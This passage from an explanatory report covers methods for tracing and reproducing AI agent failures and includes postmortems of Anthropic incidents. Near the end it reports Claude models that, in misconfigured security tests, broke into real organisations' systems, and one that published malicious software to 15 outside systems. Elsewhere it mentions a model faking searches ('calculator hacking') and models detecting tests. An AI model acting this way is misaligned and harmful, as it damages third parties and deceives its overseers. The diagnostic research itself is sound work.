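Applying the definition to every step of a 50-step run, with ten changed and ten unchanged reruns per step, would take 1,000 continuations. HPFA reduces this number by looking for a successful run of the same task, in up to eight attempts, and searching only where the two runs differ. A language model maps which steps depend on which others. Starting from the final answer, the program goes back to the nearest step the two runs share and tests the steps after it in the failed run. If no repair works, it goes further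 back.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, HPFA found a working repair for 64.6% of failed runs on one set of maths problems and 53.4% on one set of coding tasks. The better of two earlier methods found one for 30.9% and 16.8%. The methods can be compared because they all had to pass the same test, but the absolute figures are probably too high for all of them. HPFA keeps only tasks that the model sometimes solves, so some unchanged reruns would have succeeded too. The search also stops at the first repair that works, without showing that no earlier step could have been repaired, as the definition requires.

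### DoVer's tests on teams of agents

Ma and colleagues built DoVer because they doubted the labels used to score log-reading methods. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Many of the uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task. In one, the agents scrolled through an online archive, gave up, tried the archive's calendar and got stuck again, so each attempt had its own error.

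DoVer therefore tests each attempt separately:

1. A language model divides the failed run into attempts, each starting with a plan or a major change of plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
3. It writes a small correction to the coordinating agent's plan or to an instruction that the coordinator gives another agent.
4. The program loads the checkpoint for that step, inserts the correction and lets the team continue, three times in all.

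The hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns but made little or no extra progress, and as partly confirmed if they made noticeable progress but fewer than two reruns succeeded. Any other result is inconclusive. A language model judges whether the agents followed the correction and how far they got.

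The table gives results for the five-agent team Magentic-One on web research and general assistant tasks, and for a team that solves maths problems. Ma and colleagues sorted the hypotheses into these categories only for Magentic-One.

| Source of the failed runs | Attempts tested | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
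| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (maths) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The success rates are for reruns of individual attempts, so they do not measure the share of failed runs that DoVer rescued. A failed Magentic-One run contained between 2.5 and 4 tested attempts on average. In the maths test, the 49% also excludes 73 of the 214 failures, for which DoVer proposed no correction.

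Across the three Magentic-One sets, DoVer confirmed 21% of its hypotheses and refuted 20%, while 53% were inconclusive. Refutations can save an engineer a lot of time. In one case, the model's hypothesis was that a run failed because the web-browsing agent didn't find a data file. The agent had actually opened that file in the original run. When DoVer told the agent to open it, the agent did so, and the run still failed.

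The inconclusive results were useful too. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to go to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer could then repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

The weak point is the confirmation rule, which does not compare corrected reruns with unchanged ones. If a team would succeed in 30% of unchanged reruns, at least two out of three reruns would succeed about 22% of the time without any correction. Some evidence suggests that recovery was rarer than this. Two other methods, which asked for improvements only after the run had finished, rescued none of the 26 failed runs in the mixed GAIA set, but neither restarted the team from the suspected step.

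Canale and Soulis include the missing comparison. In their benchmark, a model reads a failed OpsWorld run and chooses one action to replace. The original agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, which serves as a placebo. The score is the difference:

```
score = (successes after replacement / 5) − (successes after placebo / 5)
```

The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on average over 62 failures, and there were five that no model repaired. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. Five runs with the replacement and five with the placebo are too few to judge one incident. Even if all five replacements succeeded and all five placebos failed, Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference in success rates would extend from 39 to 100 points.

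### Where reruns can mislead

A rerun can clear a real cause if another cause is enough to produce the same failure. Suppose the agent's context also contained a weekly stock report, compiled from the same feed, which showed 40 lamps as well. When the figures disagree, the agent goes by the lower one. Reruns might then give these counts, also invented:

| Corrected | Runs that over-ordered |
|---|---|
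| Nothing | 47 of 50 |
| Feed only | 46 of 50 |
| Report only | 45 of 50 |
| Feed and report | 2 of 50 |

An engineer who tested one correction at a time, or who applied DoVer's rule, would reject both hypotheses. Testing every combination would reveal the problem, but ten suspects have 1,024 combinations. It takes fewer reruns to correct all the suspects at once and, if the failure disappears, put the faults back one at a time. In this case, putting back either fault alone would make the over-orders return.

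Causal Agent Replay, one of the methods that Canale and Soulis review, uses Shapley values to divide credit between interacting steps. A step's Shapley value is the average effect of correcting it, taken over every possible order of corrections. Correcting the feed first removes 2 points of over-ordering, and correcting it after the report removes 86, so the feed's value is 44. The report's value is 46. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method has so far been validated on only two synthetic models.

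A correction can also mislead if it contains the answer. The instruction "order nothing today" would prevent the over-order in all 50 reruns without revealing its cause. In DoVer, the model that writes the corrections sees the right answer to the task but is told not to give it away. This rules out the most obvious cheating, but a hint about where to search may still solve part of the task for the agent. Canale and Soulis set a stricter limit by allowing only one replacement action and deleting explanatory text from it, so the diagnosing model cannot pass the agent a plan.

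If the engineer inserts a correction as a user's message, the agent may respond partly to the apparent sender. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented models with identical wrong claims, either as their own earlier thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from a source other than their own thoughts. One control is to insert an irrelevant message of the same length from the same sender.

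Reruns can also confirm a correction made long after the first error. Suppose an agent misreads a figure at step 7 and ignores a warning about it at step 30. Correcting either step would make the run succeed. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not address the earliest cause, and Ma and colleagues found runs that any one of several corrections could repair. In this example, improving how the agent responds to warnings may be more valuable than correcting the misreading, since it might catch many kinds of misreading.

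The agent might also have recovered from the misreading without help. If unchanged reruns from just after step 7 fail 60% of the time, and reruns with the figure corrected fail 10% of the time, the misreading greatly increased the risk of failure but did not make it certain. The outcome of the original run also depended on what happened at step 30. An accurate report would give both rates instead of naming step 7 as the cause.

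All these comparisons need the failure to recur often enough to measure. Canale and Soulis therefore kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts and whose placebo reruns succeeded no more than 20% of the time. If a failure is rare, fifty unchanged reruns would probably all be correct, so no repair could improve on that result.

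## Reproducing failures that appear once in thousands of runs

In the rare version of the lamp failure, an agent that normally checks the stock figure against a sales report over-orders once in 2,000 runs. Fifty reruns are too few to study this failure, so the engineer needs many more runs or a way to make it more common.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a failure has probability p in each run, n independent runs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

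```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
```

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Average failures per day at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1 |

A developer who tests an agent 1,000 times before release has a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure. If customers then run the agent a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

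The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the 95% upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n. Zero failures in 300 runs are therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 100. To show that a repair has cut a one-in-10,000 failure to a tenth of its former rate, an engineer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

Seeing a failure once is weak evidence of how often it happens. One failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A company that calls an incident an outlier, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, needs more evidence than having seen only one.

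The overall rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails every time on one input in 10,000 or once in 10,000 attempts on any input. Rerunning the recorded input reproduces the first kind of failure immediately but hardly helps with the second. Both patterns occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests. When the software always picked the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. By contrast, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found failures concentrated in particular inputs.

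### Making the failure more common

The engineer can find out which pattern applies by restarting the agent many times from the context recorded just before the failure. If it still over-orders only once in 2,000 runs, the cause is probably the model's random choices. If it over-orders in half the runs, something in that context makes the error more likely.

Suppose the recorded context differs from an ordinary one in two ways: the sales report timed out, and the supplier was offering a discount. The engineer changes one of these at a time and runs each version 100 times (an invented number).

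| Context | Runs that over-ordered |
|---|---|
| As recorded, with the time-out and the discount | 52 of 100 |
| Discount removed | 49 of 100 |
| Sales report restored | 0 of 100 |
| Ordinary context with only a time-out added | 51 of 100 |

The time-out accounts for the failure, and the discount has no visible effect. The engineer can now replace the sales tool with a simulated one that times out on every call, instead of waiting for a real time-out.

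This failure rate also makes it practical to shrink the context by delta debugging, running each shortened version several times instead of once. If the agent still over-orders half the time, the chance that ten runs all miss the failure is 1 in 1,024. At the original rate, testing each deletion would have taken about 6,000 runs.

To check whether the explanation holds outside the experiment, the engineer should search the production logs for every run in which the report timed out, including those that ended well, and see how often a time-out leads to an over-order. If the report times out in one run in 1,000 and the agent over-orders in half of those runs, time-outs cause a failure in one run in 2,000, which accounts for the entire observed failure rate.

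Logs may also contain thousands of inputs with only one or two runs each. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to use early results and similarities between prompts to choose which of these inputs to run more times on a fixed budget.

A coding agent's tool calls are harder to simulate than a time-out because there may be hundreds of them and they depend on files and network services. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees and let a newer model continue from a recorded point. Another language model simulated the tool results, using the original run, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool replies and read-only versions of network services.

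Access to the original run let the simulator repeat temporary service failures, which matters because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. To test the simulator's realism, they showed a model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

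### Importance sampling

Now suppose that the sales report arrives normally and the one-in-2,000 failure comes only from the model's random choices. Importance sampling lets the engineer study an altered model that fails more often and then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Each output gets the weight

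```
w(x) = p(x) / q(x)
```

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs. In this invented example, the agent can reach the bad order by two routes, and the engineer runs the altered model 1,000 times.

| Route to the order | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
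| Ignores the sales report | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Reads it and orders anyway | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.1 |

The weighted total is 0.5, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the true rate of 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The original model would produce no failures in 61% of such tests.

The method is unreliable if the altered model rarely takes one of the routes to failure. Suppose it reads the report and orders anyway only once in 100,000 runs. The weight of that failure is then 10. In about 99% of tests the failure never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0004. In the other 1% it appears and raises the estimate to about 0.0104, some 20 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but an engineer who runs one test would not know that anything was missing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* limits the error by mixing in runs of the original model. If a tenth of the runs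 come from the original, no weight can exceed 10.

Long runs make the weights less stable, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000. Tool results do not add to the problem if the tools respond to both models in the same way, because the probabilities of those results then cancel. The engineer also needs the original model's probability for every token, which a commercial service may not provide.

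Angell and colleagues create the altered model by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards harmful answers. They can have the altered model write only the opening of an answer before the original model takes over, which keeps the two probabilities closer together. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

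Sampling much rarer events requires biasing the model more strongly toward them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the model's weights (its trained parameters) through an automated search that also penalises unstable estimates. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the search included. The work is motivated by agents that might delete a database or make an irreversible payment, but the tests used two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, without tools.

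*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample rare failures without changing the model. At intervals, the program uses the model's internal state to estimate which unfinished texts are most likely to end in the failure, then shifts its sampling budget to them. Methods of this type generally split a run that looks likely to fail into copies and divide its weight among them, so each of ten copies counts for a tenth of the original run. An investigator may prefer this approach because every failure it finds comes from the original model.

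### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The methods above estimate the failure rate for a context that the engineer already suspects. A deployed agent will also meet contexts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, 2025) uses a small test to predict how risky the worst of these untested contexts will be.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A query that has never caused a failure can still have a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a million, so the probability gives information that a pass-or-fail result does not. If the behaviour consists of one specific output, a single pass through the model gives this probability without repeated sampling.

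Each probability p becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest scores in many distributions follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

```
ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b
```

for large ψ. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. The invented example below uses two measured points instead of ten.

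| Share of queries with at least this probability | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

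In the experiment closest to agents, a model received 100,000 different system prompts and answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no system prompt in the small test had made the harmful choice the more likely one, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

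The forecast also assumes that the test and the deployment contain the same kinds of input in the same proportions, but a small test can miss a rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. The choice of which scores count as extreme can also introduce error, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checking that the result is stable when that choice changes.

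Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the system so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They applied this to an agent that crosses a simple grid while avoiding rare traps, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14. Training the agent only to perform better reduced the error by about as much. The grid agent is not a language model, and neither study tested a language model that works through many tool calls. Such a forecast can help a developer decide how urgently to look for a failure, but it doesn't identify the cause.

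### Anthropic's three overlapping faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that ran the models. The investigation shows that a fault is hard to reproduce when it affects a small share of requests and depends on conditions users cannot see.

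| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Ordinary requests went to servers configured for contexts of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Unlikely tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | Rolled back from 4 September |

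The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent more of them to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic gives no shares for the other two faults.

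Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand and tried the change on a small group of users. The decline did not show up in the evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged step may not change the final result, and partly because the scores were noisy. A fault affecting 0.8% of the tasks in a 500-task benchmark would cause at most four failures and lower the score by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone can move a score of 80% by about 3.5 points in either direction.

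Users' conversations contained better evidence, but privacy controls limited Anthropic engineers' access to those that users had not submitted as feedback. Users' reports also contradicted one another, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Together, the faults looked like random deterioration. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

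The compiler fault was the hardest to reproduce. Its history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could assign the highest probability to different tokens. In August they rewrote the code to correct this and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

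The workaround had been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The results also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually reduced the problem to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's specialised chips and correct ones on ordinary processors.

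No single test separated the three causes, so the engineers combined the timing of each change, the models and platforms affected, and the specific symptoms users described. They confirmed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted it. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 or settled whether that model had been affected, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

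Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it said it would run quality checks continuously on the production servers, where they could catch a routing error. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

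### Claude Code in spring 2026

Similar complaints about Claude Code led to another investigation the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) again finds three overlapping causes, this time in the product around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten long waits, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. The other two changes were harder to trace.

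On 26 March, the company released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

Simply leaving a session idle for an hour triggered the bug, but the tests seldom included such a session. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories,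 it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The remaining cause was an instruction added on 16 April that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, the engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

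Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to release risky changes gradually. More of its staff will use the public version, which addresses a weakness of the original investigation, since engineers who use a different build may be unable to reproduce what customers see.

### When a provoked failure has a different cause

An engineer who makes a failure more common may end up studying a different failure. Jones and colleagues warn that searching for inputs that cause a behaviour can find cases too rare to occur in practice. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an edited context may no longer represent the original.

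Altering a model to make a rare failure more common can also produce a different failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that blends a model with one altered to misbehave. A reader of the post objected with a hypothetical case in which the original model occasionally calls a user a "buffoon", but the altered one tends to say "numbskull". Blending in more of the altered model would make only "numbskull" more frequent, so the experiment would provide no information about the insult users would actually receive.

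The engineer can first check the record of the original run. If the engineer provoked the lamp order with a time-out and the original trajectory contains no time-out, the experiment explains a different failure. The provoked runs should also reach the order through the same tool calls and with similar evidence in the context. When an altered model produced the failure, the engineer can calculate how probable that output is under the original model. If the original model would produce it only once in a trillion runs, it cannot explain a failure seen once in 2,000.

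A proposed cause also has to account for the observed failure rate. If time-outs cause one failure in 2,000 runs but the logs show one in 200, nine-tenths of the failures would need another cause.

Differences between the test and the real service are harder to notice. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which they called "calculator hacking", in 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own recorded conversations and compared the result with its behaviour in the real service. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. It accounted for most of the error, and with a perfectly faithful simulation the largest error in any category would have been about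 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In the same study, a detector classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. An artificial reproduction should therefore resemble the original task as closely as possible.

The last check is whether the failure disappears from production once the engineer has removed the suspected cause. In a service with a million runs a day, a one-in-2,000 failure would drop from 500 cases a day to none, and the engineer would know within hours. The wholesaler's agent orders once each morning, so it would take more than 16 years of correct orders to support the same conclusion. An operator of that size has to get nearly all its evidence from simulated runs.

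## When the agent acted reasonably on bad input

Once engineers can reproduce a failure, they have to decide whether to change the agent or the source of its input. In the case of the wholesaler's lamp order, the feed clearly needs to be repaired. Other cases are harder to judge because bad input and poor judgement can occur in the same run.

### A test for an upstream cause

To test whether the agent acted reasonably on bad input, engineers give its saved context to competent people, or to other models, and ask what they would do next. They then correct the suspected input, rerun the agent and see whether the failure disappears.

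In the first half, the readers should see everything the model had when it decided and nothing from later, so that hindsight doesn't affect their answers. They should also have the same options as the agent. If a clerk answers "I'd phone the warehouse" but the agent couldn't contact anyone, the clerk has found a missing tool, not a bad decision. People who do the job are usually better judges than models, because a model trained on similar text can share the agent's blind spots. But no clerk will read 100,000 words of context attentively, so for long runs engineers may have to rely on models from several developers.

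The second half is an ordinary counterfactual rerun, which cannot by itself show that the agent acted reasonably. An agent that ignores a sales report contradicting the feed would also stop over-ordering once the feed was corrected.

| What others do with the same context | What makes the failure disappear | Where this points |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all do the same | Correcting a record or figure | Data |
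| Nearly all do the same | Rewording a tool's description, with the data unchanged | Tool description |
| Nearly all do the same | Adding, removing or clarifying an instruction | Instruction |
| Nearly all do the same | Making the environment match what the prompt says about it | Environment |
| Nearly all act differently | Only a change of model | Model |
| Nearly all act differently | Either a corrected input or a change of model | Combination: bad input, badly handled |
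| They disagree with one another | Supplying the missing detail | An ambiguous instruction or tool description |
| Nearly all do the same | Nothing tried so far | An input nobody has tested, or a weakness the readers share |

### Kinds of bad input and their repairs

For a changed unit, the repair is a tool result that software can check. The lamp feed could return this:

```
{ "product": "lamp", "quantity": 40, "unit": "case",
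  "items_per_unit": 100, "counted_at": "05:30",
  "source": "stock feed 8.3" }
```

Engineers call such a result typed because its format specifies what kind of value each field holds. The harness can convert 40 cases into 4,000 lamps before the model reads the figure, and it can reject any result without a unit. The warehouse team could have caught the problem even earlier by comparing the new release's figures with the old ones before installing it. They would have seen the stock fall from 4,000 to 40 with no sales.

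Stale records are harder to catch. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an invented company whose procurement office had to review consultants' invoices above $50,000. In October 2024 the company lowered this limit to $25,000, but nobody updated the written procedure that its finance agent followed. When a clerk asked the agent to check a $45,000 invoice, it made five successful tool calls and advised the ordinary approval route. The internal auditors later objected. The procedure was dated January 2024, but the agent had nothing to compare it with. A better repair would be to store the limit in one place and have every procedure look it up there.

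A tool description is ambiguous if two careful readers would use the tool differently. For example, "Returns the quantity of a product" does not specify whether the quantity includes units that customers have reserved. Engineers can state the exact meaning, then give several models a set of sample requests and check that they all use the tool the same way.

When instructions conflict, the agent has to choose between them. If one requires it to keep 4,000 lamps in stock and another forbids orders above 500 without approval, it could place eight small orders and claim to have obeyed both. The people responsible for the two instructions have to decide which takes precedence and write that into the prompt.

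Another agent's error looks like any other input to the agent that receives it. In Microsoft's fictional case, a pricing agent with a new model sent malformed prices to a payment agent. The engineers can run a failing request through both versions of the pricing model and compare the outputs. They would know to look there if every price carried its provenance (the name and version of the agent that produced it). Someone examining the payment agent could then see that the pricing model had changed at 3:15 that morning, two minutes before the first failed checkout.

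The prompt may also describe the environment falsely, for example by telling the agent that it has no internet access when it does. Someone has to verify such statements before the run, because an agent that accepts them may explain away evidence that contradicts them.

As a last defence, the harness can block an action when data conflict. Yesterday's stock minus yesterday's sales should be close to today's figure. The rule needs some tolerance, since a gap of a few lamps may only reflect the time of the count, but a gap of 99% should stop the order until someone has investigated. The same rule would have helped with the invoice. The supplier's record showed that procurement had to review its work, and the purchase order showed that procurement's approval was still pending. Zhao and colleagues attribute the agent's neglect of these fields to the outdated procedure, which did not mention them.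 This is debatable, because an experienced clerk might well have stopped at the word "pending". If most clerks would have, both bad input and poor handling caused the failure.

### Why a patch in the last prompt is seldom enough

The quickest fix for the lamp orders would be to add a line to the purchasing prompt telling the agent to multiply the feed's figure by 100. It would work the next morning, but only for that agent. The web shop would still show customers that only 40 lamps were left, and the accounts would value the stock at a hundredth of its worth. Once the warehouse team switched the feed back, the patch would also make the agent read 4,000 lamps as 400,000 and order nothing until the shelves were empty.

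A patch also tends to cover only the form of the error that someone has already seen. In Microsoft's case, the obvious fault was a currency sign in front of the price. But the new model also wrote long explanations, which overfilled the context, and some prices were malformed when the text was cut short. A payment agent patched to ignore currency signs would still have failed on those malformed prices. Microsoft warns that repairing the payment agent alone does not prevent a recurrence, but accepts this repair as an alternative to restoring the old model.

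A local patch makes sense as a stopgap, or when the source belongs to someone else. The wholesaler cannot make a supplier's website state its units, but it can have all its agents read the site through one shared tool that checks and labels the values, so that a single correction protects every agent.

### Programs that assign a failure to a component

TRACE automates the search for the faulty part of the context. It uses language models in three stages:

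1. A detector looks through conversations for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a user who corrects the agent or rephrases a request.
2. A root-cause program states what the user expected and what the agent delivered. It then works backwards from the answer to the earliest step that introduced the difference. It reads only the trajectory and relies heavily on the chain of thought, which often names the document the agent was following.
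3. A recommender treats this result as a hypothesis. It opens the prompts, procedures and documents themselves, and proposes to create, update or delete something, or to change nothing. A person reviews the proposal.

In the invoice case, the root-cause program scored the outdated procedure 0.85 and the agent's search for the supplier's contract 0.15. The scores of all the steps add up to 1.25, so they rank the possible causes but are not shares of the blame.

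Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 60 synthetic conversations in which they had planted a fault. The faults were outdated procedures, outdated or missing documents, wrong tool descriptions, gaps in the system prompt and searches that failed to find the right document.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Named the step that introduced the fault | 72.7% | 59% to 85% |
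| Had that step among its top three | 85.0% | 73% to 95% |
| Chose the right kind of change | 96% | 87% to 100% |
| Chose the right file to change | 82% | 69% to 92% |

The root-cause program identified the right type of component for every fault in a procedure or system prompt, 83.3% of faults in the document collection, and 66.7% of faults in tools. Tool faults are harder to identify because a bad database query can come from the tool's description or from the procedure that led the agent to run the query.

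Reading the files helped the recommender most when the problem was a faulty document. It chose the right kind of change in 83% of these cases with access to the files and in 33% without it. A missing document looks much like an outdated one in the conversation alone, because the user corrects the agent either way.

These results need some caution. On ten of the longer conversations, the program identified the right step in only four. Neither 72.7% nor 96% corresponds to a whole number of 60 cases, and the confidence intervals fit a sample of about 45, so the scores may cover fewer conversations than stated. The 82% that Zhao and colleagues call "fix effectiveness" measures only how often the system proposed the right kind of change to the right file. They did not rerun the agent with the change in place. They also attribute every fault to the context, and TRACE has no category for a fault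 in the model, so it cannot show whether an agent was misled or acted recklessly.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, offers a similar analysis in its testing library, Strands Evals. A language model labels each failure as primary, secondary or tertiary, depending on whether it arose independently or followed from another. It also judges how far the failure spread, from ending the task to a brief detour that the agent corrected within a turn or two. It then recommends one of three kinds of fix:

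| Fix | When it applies |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Missing guidelines, incorrect reasoning |
| Tool description | Confusing parameters, unclear capabilities, undocumented limits |
| Others | Bugs in a tool, API errors, infrastructure faults |

Strands Agents advises engineers to fix primary failures first, because doing so often removes the other failures too. The categories are coarse, though. The lamp order would fall under "others", from which the engineer would learn only to look outside the agent's prompts. A failure caused by the model's poor judgement would fall under "system prompt", even if no prompt could fix it.

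The program may also discard the evidence it needs. When a session is too long, the program keeps only the steps above and below each failure in the trace's tree. In the lamp run, the stock query and the order both sit directly under the run as a whole, so the query is neither above nor below the order and could be dropped.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second such disclosure by a major laboratory that month. The first, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs.

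In every run, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could search. But it did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The models drew different conclusions when they reached real systems.

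| Model | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised that it had found a real company with the fictional target's name; in two runs, reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Mythos 5 | Noted that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that unfamiliar security certificates and the date, 2026, proved a simulation | Published the software, which ran on 15 outside systems, and used one company's leaked credentials |
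| An internal research model | Took the real systems for part of the exercise, then realised that one had no connection to it | Broke into that system, then stopped |

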